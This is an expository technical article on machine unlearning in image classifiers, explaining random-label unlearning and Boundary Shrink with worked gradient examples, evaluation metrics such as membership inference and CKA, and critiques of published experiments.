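# Random-Label and Decision-Boundary Unlearning in Neural Networks

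## What unlearning asks of a trained classifier

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The chosen examples are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. One family of methods, developed mostly on neural networks that classify images, teaches the network false labels for the forget set. Random-label unlearning picks these labels at random. Boundary Shrink assigns each forget-set example to its nearest wrong class, and Boundary Expanding assigns them all to an extra class whose output the engineer then deletes.

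Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to delete their personal data, and in February 2026 the European Data Protection Board listed erasure among the GDPR rights that people exercise most often. California's privacy statutes also grant a right to deletion, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of ways to stop models memorising data. An organisation can delete a person's row from a database, but it can't remove a training example from a neural network in the same way, because every example adjusted the same large set of weights.

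France's data protection authority, the CNIL, takes the view in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that erasure rights apply to the model itself unless the model is anonymous. It ranks retraining as the most effective remedy, but accepts that a developer may in principle refuse a request because retraining is so expensive, for example when a public figure asks for removal from a large language model. Juliussen and colleagues, quoted by Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues in *Models in the dark* (2026), disagree and hold that Article 17 gives people a legal basis to demand full retraining. The CNIL warns that if unlearning techniques improve, developers will have to grant some of the requests they can refuse today.

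Privacy is only one reason to remove data. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) also lists out-of-date examples, wrong labels, harmful biases and poisoned samples, which an attacker planted to corrupt the model. Hospitals face a similar problem when they retire a scanner or change a clinical protocol.

The usual standard for unlearning is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, so the forget set cannot have influenced it. The drawback is that retraining is slow. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, timed several methods on ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, after removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Retraining took 43.29 minutes, random-label unlearning 2.64, Boundary Shrink 0.43 and Boundary Expanding 0.26. Retraining therefore took about 16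 times as long as random-label unlearning and more than 160 times as long as Boundary Expanding. A single 43-minute run is tolerable, but an operator who relies on retraining must repeat it for every new batch of requests.

### From image to label

A classifier of this kind has two parts. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write it as

$$f(x) = W\phi(x) + b.$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature extractor, which consists of all the layers except the last. It turns an image $x$ into a vector called the representation. The last layer, with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, is the classifier head. For each class $k$, it has a row of weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$, which it uses to compute a score called the logit, $z_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

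The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for an example with label $y$ is $-\log p_y$. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph the logits 4 for automobile, 2 for truck and 1 for ship. Softmax yields probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the label is automobile, the loss is 0.17. If someone relabels the photograph as a truck, the loss rises to 2.17. Fine-tuning (further training from the existing weights) will reduce this loss by raising the truck logit relative to the automobile logit, and every method that unlearns through false labels relies on this effect.

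The decision boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of inputs at which their logits tie for the maximum, so that $z_i(x) = z_j(x) = \max_k z_k(x)$. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) gives the same definition for any pair of classes; a tie for second place does not count. Among raw pixels the boundary can be a very complicated surface. Among representations it is flat, because the tie condition reduces to

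$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot\phi(x) + b_i - b_j = 0.$$

Fine-tuning can therefore move an image from one class to another in two ways. It can change the head, which moves the flat decision boundary past the image's unchanged representation, or it can change the feature extractor, which moves the representation itself. Both can produce the same predicted label and the same accuracy, but if only the head changes, the network still encodes the image exactly as it did before.

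### Removing a class and removing scattered examples

Class forgetting means unlearning every example of one or more classes. Sample forgetting means unlearning scattered examples whose classes stay in the model. The two tasks have opposite targets, so sample forgetting is not just a smaller version of class forgetting.

In *CoUn*, Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) retrained reference models on CIFAR-10 for both cases. The first, trained without any trucks, labelled 0% of the removed trucks as trucks. It labelled 69.32% of them as automobiles, 13.47% as airplanes and 12.60% as ships. The second, trained without a random 10% of all images, labelled 97.42% of the removed trucks as trucks, because it had learned what trucks look like from the thousands that remained. Gao and colleagues removed whole classes on three benchmarks, and their retrained references scored 0.00% on the missing classes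 whether they removed one class or twenty.

Fan and colleagues retrained a reference network without a random tenth of the training images, scattered across all ten classes. It labelled 94.76% of the removed images correctly, close to its 94.26% accuracy on the ordinary test set. When they removed half of the training images instead, the two figures were 92.09% and 91.72%. The figures are close because the removed images are as new to the retrained network as the test images, so it should do about as well on both.

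The same reference scored 100% on the images it did train on. Training on an image therefore raised accuracy by only about five percentage points, which is all that sample forgetting should remove. A tenth of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 5,000, and the reference still classifies about 4,740 of those correctly. An unlearning method that drives forget accuracy to 0% makes the network misclassify all 5,000, overshooting the target by more than 94 points.

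Which images account for the five points? Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a memorisation score due to Feldman. For a training example $i$ with image $x_i$ and label $y_i$ in a dataset $D$, it is

$$\Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid f \text{ trained on } D] - \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid f \text{ trained on } D \text{ without } i],$$

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training. A typical photograph of a cat scores near zero, since the network would have got it right anyway. A photograph of a cat with the label "chair" scores high: only a network that trained on that very example would answer "chair". If the forget set contains nothing but low-scoring examples, the correct response to a deletion request is to leave the model almost untouched, however odd that may look to the person who made the request.

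### What the common measures record

Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set examples, or of test examples from the same class, that still get their original label. Some authors report the complement, so the 5.24% "unlearning accuracy" that Fan and colleagues give for their reference is a forget accuracy of 94.76%. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) treats this standard measure as inapplicable to scattered examples because they belong to classes the model keeps. That seems too strict, since forget accuracy is still informative when compared with the reference's, as long as lower isn't assumed to be better.

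Retain accuracy is accuracy on the remaining data. It can be measured on training images, to show whether the network still fits the retain set, or on test images of the retained classes, to show whether it still generalises. Networks usually score higher on the training images, so a retain accuracy means little unless the reader knows which images were used.

In membership inference, an attacker looks at a model's outputs for an example and guesses whether the example was in the training data. Networks tend to be more confident on images they trained on, and the attacker can use this difference to guess. An unlearned model should again match the reference's score, which need not be zero. In a class-forgetting experiment in *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026), the attack scored 81.1% on the original model and 26.3% on a retrained one. Gao and colleagues leave the test out of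 their work on class forgetting because they want to know whether knowledge of a class is recoverable, not whether one person's photograph was in the data.

A linear probe tests the representation directly. The researcher freezes the feature extractor and trains a new linear classifier on its representations, using the true labels for all classes, including the forgotten one. If the new classifier can identify the forgotten class, the representation still separates it from the others. Successful unlearning need not reduce this accuracy to zero either. When Gao and colleagues probed a network retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, the probe reached 77.35% accuracy on the missing class, largely because features learned from the other nine classes transfer to the tenth.

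Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, scores how similar two models' representations of the same inputs are. Put one model's representations into a matrix $X$ with a row for each input, do the same for the other model with $Y$, and subtract the average row from each. Then the matrix $K = XX^\top$ lists the dot product of every pair of inputs, which amounts to a map of the inputs that the first model places near each other. With $L = YY^\top$ as the second model's map, the ratio

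$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

measures how well the two maps agree, with each sum running over all pairs of inputs $i$ and $j$. The score goes from 0 to 1, and 1 means the same geometry up to rotation and scale. Even perfect unlearning should not be expected to reach 1. Yong and colleagues compared one retrained network with ten others that had different random seeds, and the average score was 0.800 on the forget set and 0.926 on the retain set.

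### Two goals under one name

So far the retrained reference has served as the target. In its formal version, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from Neel and colleagues, $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full dataset, $S$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities over possible models. For every set $R$ of possible weights it requires

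$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, nobody could tell the unlearned model from a retrained one by any test at all. Larger values allow more of a difference. Forget accuracy and the other measures are stand-ins for this comparison, which is very hard to carry out on the weights of a real network.

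Kurmanji and colleagues cite two objections to this standard. Thudi and colleagues proved that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so weights that match a retrained model's do not prove that the data's influence is gone. Goel and colleagues point out that retraining under different settings gives different models, so a mismatch with one particular retrained model does not prove that unlearning failed. The second objection is much weaker when the comparison is with a group of retrained models, as in the CKA experiment above. The first is harder to answer, but it is more an objection to inspecting the finished weights than to retraining as a goal.

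Other authors want a model that gets the forget set wrong. *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (Nahass, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adopts this goal and acknowledges that it departs from the usual definition. Nahass, Wang and colleagues want to maintain clinical models, and they argue that forced misclassification guarantees that withdrawn images stop contributing to predictions. Kurmanji and colleagues had already tied the choice of goal to the application. For removing biases, they want the highest possible error on the forget set, because the assigned labels there reflect unwanted behaviour. For privacy, they want the error only as high as a retrained model's, since conspicuously bad performance on an example can reveal that someone asked for its removal.

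Forcing a classifier away from its original labels can improve it or harm it, depending largely on whether those labels were right. If an image of a cat is labeled "chair", a model that stops answering "chair" has improved, and a retrained model would most likely stop too. If a scan from a retired machine carries a correct diagnosis, forcing the model away from that diagnosis makes it worse on similar scans, so providing the guarantee that Nahass and colleagues describe results in wrong answers.

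Triantafillou and colleagues draw another distinction that is easily confused with this one. They use "untraining" to mean removing the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, and "unlearning" to mean removing the whole concept those examples represent. If the forget set is fifty truck photographs, the goal of untraining is a model retrained without those fifty, which would still recognise trucks, while the goal of unlearning is a model retrained without any trucks. Neither goal requires wrong answers as such. When the forget set contains every truck, as in class forgetting, the two goals are the same.

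Training on false labels optimizes directly for misclassification, and its loss on the forget set does not refer to a retrained model. For scattered examples, this means aiming for 0% accuracy on the forget set, whereas the retrained reference reaches 94%. For a whole class, both goals put forget accuracy at 0%, but the wrong answers they call for can still differ. The reference that Khalil and colleagues trained without trucks classified 69% of them as automobiles, whereas a uniform draw over the nine wrong classes would assign about 11% to each.

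## How random labels overwrite what was learned

The simplest false label is one drawn at random. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, introduced one of the first methods for unlearning with random labels. To remove a whole class, they replace the label of each of its examples with a random wrong one, then train the network further on the full dataset, including the retain set, for a few epochs (passes through the data). To remove single examples, they replace each one with a small number of copies and give every copy its own random wrong label. The copies presumably give a few images enough weight to matter among tens of thousands of others. A drawback is that the organisation has to keep using the data that someone wants deleted. Graves and colleagues reply that the GDPR allows up to a month for erasure, and their method needs far less.

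Later papers have muddled the names. Graves and colleagues call relabelling simply "Unlearning". They reserve "Amnesiac Unlearning" for a different method, in which the model's owner records during training how each batch of examples changed the weights. When a deletion request arrives, the owner subtracts the changes from every batch that contained the data:

$$\theta' = \theta - \sum_{b\,\in\,\text{affected batches}} \Delta_b .$$

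The result differs from a retrained model because each later update started from weights that the deleted batches had already altered. The method works best for removing a few examples. Accuracy stayed close to its old level when Graves and colleagues removed up to 1% of the batches. It dropped quickly beyond that, so they recommended relabelling for larger removals.

Many later authors nevertheless use "amnesiac" for relabelling. For instance, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) list "amnesiac relabeling" among existing methods in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They credit the random-label objective to Golatkar and colleagues (2020), while other authors credit Hayase and colleagues (2020). An "Amnesiac" result may come from either of the two methods, so it is worth checking which one was used before comparing results across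 papers.

### From a false label to the logits

Recent papers write random-label unlearning as a single loss. With $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set, the version that Habbati and colleagues use is

$$\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f} -\log p_{\tilde y}(x) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r} -\log p_y(x),$$

where $\tilde y$ is a label drawn uniformly from all the classes except the true one, $y$. The left-hand term is cross-entropy on the false labels. The right-hand term is ordinary training on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the version that uses no retain data. Mixing both sets together and training on the mixture, as Graves and colleagues do for a class, amounts to choosing $\lambda = |D_r|/|D_f|$, which is 9 when the forget set is a tenth of the data. SalUn minimises the same loss but changes only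 some of the weights.

What does one false label do? For an example with assigned label $t$, the loss is

$$-\log p_t = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Its derivative with respect to the logit $z_k$ is the predicted probability minus the target, which is $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the assigned label and $p_k$ otherwise. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive value lowers a logit and a negative value raises it. If the earlier photograph, with logits of 4 for automobile, 2 for truck and 1 for ship, is labeled a truck, the gradient is 0.84 on automobile, −0.89 on truck and 0.04 on ship. If training could adjust the logits directly, a single step of size one would change them to 3.16, 2.89 and 0.96, nearly closing the gap between automobile and truck.

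With random labels, the assigned class varies from draw to draw, so the average gradient over draws is more informative than the gradient for a single draw. Suppose there are ten classes and each label is drawn uniformly from the nine wrong ones. The average gradient is $p_y$ on the true logit and $p_k - \tfrac19$ on each wrong one. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly, each wrong class has a probability of about 0.0011, and the average gradient is 0.99 on the true logit and about −0.11 on each wrong one. Training therefore pushes the true logit down about nine times as much as it raises each of the others.

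When the wrong classes share their probability evenly, the gradient on each of them is $-p_y/9$. Every gradient is therefore proportional to $p_y$ and shrinks as the network assigns less probability to the true class. When that probability is 0.10, the gradient is only 0.10 on the true class and −0.011 on each wrong class.

In practice, the network rarely gives the wrong classes equal probability. If, partway through unlearning, it gives a truck photograph a probability of 0.2 for truck and 0.5 for automobile, the average gradient is 0.2 on truck and 0.39 on automobile. Training then pushes automobile down harder than truck, the label it is supposed to remove. Random labels even out every preference among the classes, including those that reflect the resemblance between trucks and automobiles, which the network could have learned from other data. The reference model that Khalil and colleagues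 retrained without trucks still showed that resemblance.

The same gradient passes from the logits into the rest of the network. Each row $w_k$ of the classifier head changes in proportion to its logit's gradient times the representation $\phi(x)$. With even wrong classes, the gradient on the representation itself is

$$p_y\,(w_y - \bar w),$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the nine wrong rows. Training therefore pushes the representation away from the direction that marks its own class and towards the average of all the others, rather than towards any particular neighbour. But this push also contains the factor $p_y$. If the head changes fast enough to bring the true-class probability near zero, the feature extractor receives almost no further push from the forget set, however clearly the representation still encodes the class.

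### Where the training settles

If the labels keep changing, training pushes the network to minimise its average loss over the nine wrong labels, $-\tfrac19\sum_{k\neq y}\log p_k$, on each forget-set image. Probability on the true class does not lower this loss, and for a fixed total probability on the wrong classes, the sum of logarithms is largest when they share it equally. The loss is therefore lowest when each wrong class has probability one ninth and the true class has zero, which gives a loss of $\ln 9$, or about 2.20. The confident network in the example starts at 6.80. It can approach the minimum but never reach it, because a probability of exactly zero would require an infinitely low logit.

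Some implementations also allow the true label in the draw. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 18 unlearning methods, uses a version called Successive Random Labels, which draws from all the classes at every epoch. With ten classes, the optimum is then a probability of one tenth for each class, with a loss of $\ln 10$, about 2.30. A network at this optimum should still give the original label about one time in ten, whereas a network at the optimum for draws that exclude the true label never gives it. With a hundred classes the rate is only about one in a hundred, so the difference hardly matters.

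How often the labels change matters more. If each image keeps one random label throughout training, its target is a single wrong class, and the lowest possible loss is zero rather than 2.20. To reach zero, the network has to memorise an arbitrary label for every forget-set image. Cadet and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues showing that large networks easily fit randomly labelled data. The network would then confidently classify one truck as a frog and another as a ship, and so store new information about the images it was meant to forget. Redrawing the labels every epoch prevents this, because a label memorised in one epoch is usually wrong in the next.

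Graves and colleagues appear to relabel once, before training begins, but other papers cite them for a version that redraws the labels each epoch. Over a short run, the two versions should differ less than their optima do. Images of the same class have similar representations, so their conflicting fixed labels largely average out in the early epochs, before the network has learned to tell the images apart. Redrawn labels are also uneven at first, because after five epochs an image has received, on average, only about four of the nine possible wrong labels.

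The copies that Graves and colleagues insert for single examples fall between these cases. If an image has three copies, labelled bird, frog and ship, the loss is lowest when the model gives each label a probability of one third, where it equals $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. In *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning*, Li and Ghosh (2023) handle each deletion request by training on one batch that contains the same image under every wrong label. Because the batch includes every wrong label, the labels are no longer random, and the batch produces exactly the average gradient derived above. A soft target, as used in label smoothing, would produce the same gradient. The computation per request depends on the number of classes, not on the size of the dataset.

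Li and Ghosh tested this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, with a small convolutional network. After 100 deletions, accuracy on the ordinary test set was 99.02%, the same as before. After 600, it was 96.99%, against 99.14% for retraining. Accuracy on the removed digits was 99.00% after 100 deletions, which matches both the retrained and the original model, so the comparison can't distinguish successful unlearning from no change. The choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) had a large effect. With Adam, accuracy fell quickly to about 10%, the level of random guessing. With AdaDelta, it didn't drop over 50 to 400 deletions, possibly because AdaDelta took smaller steps. Li and Ghosh propose certifying each removal by comparing the model's distribution with a retrained one's, but they don't carry out the analysis, and they wrongly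 call the removal effect "self-explanatory".

All these versions are easier to run than gradient ascent, the other common way to push a network off its old answers, because their loss has a minimum. Gradient ascent keeps the true labels and maximises the loss on them. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) present both objectives in *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators*, where they call relabelling "label obfuscation". In the ascent version, the forget term to minimise is $\log p_y$, which has no lowest value. It is −4.6 at a true-class probability of 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001. The push on the true logit is $1 - p_y$, so it starts at 0.01 for the confident network and grows towards 1 as forgetting succeeds. Unless the retain term holds it back or the engineer stops in time, the ascent can go on distorting the weights long after the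 network has stopped giving the old label. With random labels, the push weakens as the loss approaches its minimum, though that minimum may not be the right place for the network to settle.

### The 2020 experiments

Graves and colleagues tested relabelling with ResNet-18 on MNIST and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the data to be forgotten was very low within two epochs of relabelled training and practically zero after five, while accuracy on the other data stayed high. After ten epochs of their baseline, "naive retraining", the model still correctly classified about 40% of the data to be forgotten.

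The baseline's name is misleading, because the method is fine-tuning. It continues training the original network without the forget set, in the hope that the network will forget those examples. The comparison therefore lacks what the field now calls a retrained reference, which is a network trained from scratch without the forget set. The results show that false labels remove the old answers much faster than this fine-tuning does, but not whether the final network resembles one that never saw the forget set.

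For the membership attack, Graves and colleagues targeted a set of individual CIFAR-100 images. They trained 16 shadow models, which stand in for the target network and whose training data the attacker knows, and used them to train the attack to detect training images from a model's outputs. They then measured recall, the share of training images that the attack correctly identifies.

| Epochs of further training | Naive retraining | Relabelling |
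|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Relabelling reduced recall from 0.975 to zero in one epoch. The baseline took three epochs to reach zero, but its first had already removed nine tenths of the attack's success, so relabelling's lead was small. All the non-zero figures are multiples of 1/119, which suggests that the test used 119 images or a small multiple of that. A recall of zero can also be misleading, because conspicuous errors can reveal the removal.

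A third test used model inversion, in which an attacker starts from a nearly blank image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the network's score for a chosen class. On MNIST, the attack could produce a recognisable 3 from the original network. It produced nothing useful after one epoch of relabelling, but still produced somewhat recognisable shapes after ten epochs of the baseline. Graves and colleagues knew of no acceptable numerical measure, so they judged the images by eye, picking the most recognisable from several attempts.

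The attack in this test follows the gradient of the class score rather than examining the network's internals. Relabelling trains that score directly, so a changed classifier head could be enough to defeat the attack. Graves and colleagues wrote that neither accuracy nor the two attacks measure how much information about the data remains in the network.

### When forgotten and retained images look alike

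When the forget set is a whole class, such as trucks, the two halves of the loss rarely conflict because the retain set contains no trucks. Forgetting scattered examples is harder. Suppose the forget set is a random tenth of the training images and the network can't distinguish a forget-set truck from a retained one. If the engineer mixes all the data together, nine trucks in ten have the label "truck" and the tenth has a random wrong label. The loss is then lowest when the network gives every truck a probability of 0.90 for truck and about 0.01 for each other class. With equal weight on the two halves ($\lambda = 1$), those probabilities become 0.50 and 0.06. The network still classifies the images as trucks in both cases, and would until $\lambda$ fell below one ninth.

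To give wrong answers only on the forget set, the network has to use details that distinguish those images from others. It therefore has to memorise them more closely or make better use of what it had already memorised.

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, put this conflict into equations. In their model there are two classes, and each image consists of $P$ patches. One patch contains a signal, which is a fixed vector $v$ for one class and $-v$ for the other. The remaining patches contain random noise $\xi_i$ that is specific to image $i$. The classifier is a two-layer convolutional network. Each of its filters, the weight vectors that it compares with every patch, can be written as

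$$w = w^{(0)} + j\,\kappa\,\frac{v}{\|v\|^2} + \frac{1}{P-1}\sum_i \zeta_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}.$$

Here $w^{(0)}$ is the filter's starting value and $j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the class it supports. $\kappa$ measures how much of the shared signal the filter has learned, and $\zeta_i$ measures how much of image $i$'s private noise it has memorised. A network that generalises well has a large $\kappa$ and small $\zeta_i$.

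Tang and Khanna then derive how each batch of random-label training changes these numbers. Up to a positive constant, the change in the signal is

$$\Delta\kappa \;\propto\; \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{retain}} a_i \;-\; \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{forget}} a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is one minus the probability that the network gives to the label it is training on, or zero if the image does not activate the filter. Retained images strengthen the signal and forget-set images weaken it. The noise behaves differently. Each $\zeta_i$ depends on image $i$'s own label, rising if that label matches the filter's class and falling if it doesn't, and no other image enters its update. The forget set can therefore damage the shared signal, while the private noise gives the network a way to fit a false label on one image without changing its answer on the rest.

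Random labels can do the most damage at the start, when the network is still confident in the true labels. Suppose a batch has 90 retained images and 10 from the forget set, all 100 activate the filter, and the network gives every true label a probability of 0.99. Each retained image contributes 0.01 towards strengthening the filter's signal, for a total of 0.9. Each forget-set image carries a random label with a probability of 0.01, so it contributes 0.99 towards weakening the signal, for a total of 9.9. The signal therefore shrinks even though retained images outnumber the others nine to one, and it keeps shrinking until the network's confidence on the retained images has fallen enough for their contribution to reverse the decline.

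Tang and Khanna's theorems are about gradient ascent, not random labels. They compare stochastic gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the loss at the worst point near the current weights and usually makes the network memorise less noise. The theorems assume that the patch dimension $d$ is much larger than the number $n$ of training images, that the learning rate and starting weights are small, that the original labels are correct, and that the retain set is more than half the data and has at least its proportional weight in the loss.

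Under these conditions, SAM still suppresses noise from the retain set but memorises noise from the forget set about as much as ordinary descent does. Ordinary descent reaches a low test error if the signal's length exceeds a constant times $(d/n)^{1/4}P\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. If the length is below a smaller multiple of the same quantity, ordinary descent has a test error of at least 10%, while SAM's remains low.

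Tang and Khanna say only that SAM's benefits "trivially apply" to random labels, but the calculation above gives a reason to doubt this. Under gradient ascent, a forget-set image keeps its true label and contributes only 0.01 at the start, so the retained images outweigh the forget set from the first step, which they don't do under random labels. The two-class setting also fits random labels poorly because each image has only one possible wrong label. Redrawing the label from the wrong classes then changes nothing, the lowest loss is $\ln 1 = 0$, and the optimum is a confident wrong answer. Tang and Khanna extend the model to many classes by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no problem, but this does not reproduce the levelling that happens when the labels vary over nine alternatives.

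In Tang and Khanna's experiments, a variant of SAM modestly improved random-label unlearning. They compare the unlearned model's accuracy with that of a retrained reference on the retain, forget and test sets, then multiply the three results and report the product as a percentage. The SAM variant raised the average score from 75.1 to 77.0 on CIFAR-100 and from 82.6 to 83.9 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

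Random labels may remove too much. They can also leave the network relying on the wrong feature, as Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) show in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*. They construct a two-class problem in which each input contains a shortcut and a pair of numbers. The shortcut is a number that always agrees with the label. The product of the pair agrees with the label in the retain set and contradicts it in the forget set. They scale the pair so that its evidence cancels over the full data. A network trained on everything uses only the shortcut. A network retrained without the forget set comes to rely on the product, and the shortcut's relative strength shrinks to zero.

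Dolgova and colleagues proved that random-label unlearning does not get there, however long it runs. If the forget set is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, the strength of the shortcut relative to the product feature settles at

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon},$$

with or without further training on the retain set. (Strength here is the variance that a feature accounts for in the representation.) The ratio is 4.5 for a forget set of a tenth and 49.5 for one of a hundredth, while retraining takes it to zero. The reason is visible in the construction. Random labels reward the network for having no preference between the classes on forget-set images, and it can achieve this by learning just enough of the product feature to cancel the shortcut on those images. It has no need to give the shortcut up. Gradient ascent does eventually reach the retrained balance, but it can take nearly as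 long as retraining.

Dolgova and colleagues designed this example to make the features cancel, so it proves that the failure is possible but is weak evidence of how common it is. They also tested a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, where the forget set was one class from each of the dataset's 20 groups of related classes, or a fifth of the training data. They then froze each network's feature extractor and trained a new head on it to identify 102 kinds of flower. Accuracy was 89.71% with the original network's features and 90.29% with those of a network retrained without the forget set. After random-label unlearning, it was 75.46%, the lowest of the eight methods they compared. In that experiment, the false labels damaged features that the original network had and that retraining would have kept.

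## How shrinking and expanding a decision boundary work

Random labeling ignores which classes look alike. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) wanted false labels that lead to more realistic mistakes, and in *Boundary Unlearning* they proposed two methods for forgetting a whole class, Boundary Shrink and Boundary Expanding. One intended use is face recognition, where each person is a separate class, so fulfilling one person's deletion request requires forgetting a class.

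### Where a retrained network places the missing class

Chen and colleagues began by training a network without one class and plotting where it placed that class's images. The remaining classes formed separate clusters, and the images of the missing class were scattered among them, mostly near cluster edges. An image near an edge is close to a decision boundary, so the network classifies it with little confidence.

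They drew two goals from this plot. To keep the network accurate, an unlearning method should break up only the forgotten class's region and leave the boundaries between the other classes alone. To protect privacy, it should push the forgotten images to the edges of the other clusters, where an attacker would struggle to tell them apart from images the network never saw.

Later work supports the claim about neighbouring classes better than the one about edges. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) left out each CIFAR-10 class in turn, and the retrained networks assigned the missing images mainly to a few similar classes. The network retrained without automobiles mostly classified them as trucks. However, a plot of its representations shows the automobiles mixed in with the trucks, which is hard to reconcile with their being at the edge. They also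 trained a simple classifier to distinguish trucks from the other retained classes using only the truck logit. It labelled 90.1% of automobiles as trucks, and in a matching test on handwritten digits, 74.6% of 8s were labelled as 3s. Neither percentage measures distance to a boundary, and two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional data can distort distances, so it remains unclear whether the missing images lie at the edges.

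Chen and colleagues object to random labels because these labels also shift the boundaries of the remaining classes in random directions. *Supplementary Materials for CLUE*, the appendix to a paper on unlearning for mobile devices, suggests that this happens because a random label may belong to a distant class, and the network may have to reshape much of its decision space to put the image there. According to the same appendix, nearest-class labels may cause a milder version of this problem. Two similar truck images can have different nearest classes, and training then pulls them apart, one towards automobile and the other towards ship.

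### Boundary Shrink

Boundary Shrink starts from the original network, with weights $w_0$, and treats each forget-set image $x$ with label $y$ as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y, w_0)\big).$$

2. Run the original network on the moved image $x'$ and record the class it predicts.
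3. Throw away $x'$ and fine-tune the network on the unmoved image $x$ with the recorded class as its label.

The first step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which attackers use to fool classifiers with changes too small for people to notice. Here the change doesn't need to be hidden, so Chen and colleagues can use a relatively large $\varepsilon$ and a single step. Because the formula uses only the sign of the gradient, every pixel changes by the full $\varepsilon$ even when the network is very confident and its gradients are tiny.

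A small example makes the procedure concrete. Suppose each input consists of two numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and the network computes three logits:

$$A = 2x_1,\qquad B = 2x_2,\qquad C = -x_1 - x_2 .$$

The example to forget is the point $(1, 0.6)$, which belongs to class A. Its logits for A, B and C are 2, 1.2 and −1.6, which give probabilities of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02. The gradient of the loss is about −0.66 for $x_1$ and 0.59 for $x_2$, so the step direction is $(-1, +1)$. Moving in this direction lowers A's logit and raises B's by the same amount, while C's stays at −1.6.

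| $\varepsilon$ | Moved point | Logit A | Logit B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.6) | 2.0 | 1.2 | A |
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.7) | 1.8 | 1.4 | A |
| 0.2 | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 | tie |
| 0.3 | (0.7, 0.9) | 1.4 | 1.8 | B |

With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the recorded label is B, so the network trains on the original point $(1, 0.6)$ as an example of B. Suppose it takes one gradient step of size 0.5 on the weights that produce the three logits. The boundary between A and B moves from $x_2 = x_1$ to roughly $x_2 = 0.54\,x_1$. The point is now just inside B's region, and A's region has shrunk on the side bordering B.

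A random label would be B half the time and C the other half, since those are the only two wrong classes. To move this point into class B, training must close a gap of 0.8 between the logits. For C the gap is 3.6, and the same single step leaves the point in class A. That step also turns the boundary between B and C, the two classes that should stay as they are, by nearly 11 degrees when the label is C but only about 4.5 degrees when it is B.

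So far the example is consistent with Chen and colleagues' objection to random labels. But the two labels turn the boundary in opposite directions, and the average of the two updates turns it by only about 2 degrees, less than Boundary Shrink does. The objection therefore applies best to random labels that the engineer draws once and keeps. If the engineer redraws them often, many of the unwanted shifts cancel. Boundary Shrink, however, keeps expanding the same neighbouring class, which can take space from other retained classes as well as from the forgotten one.

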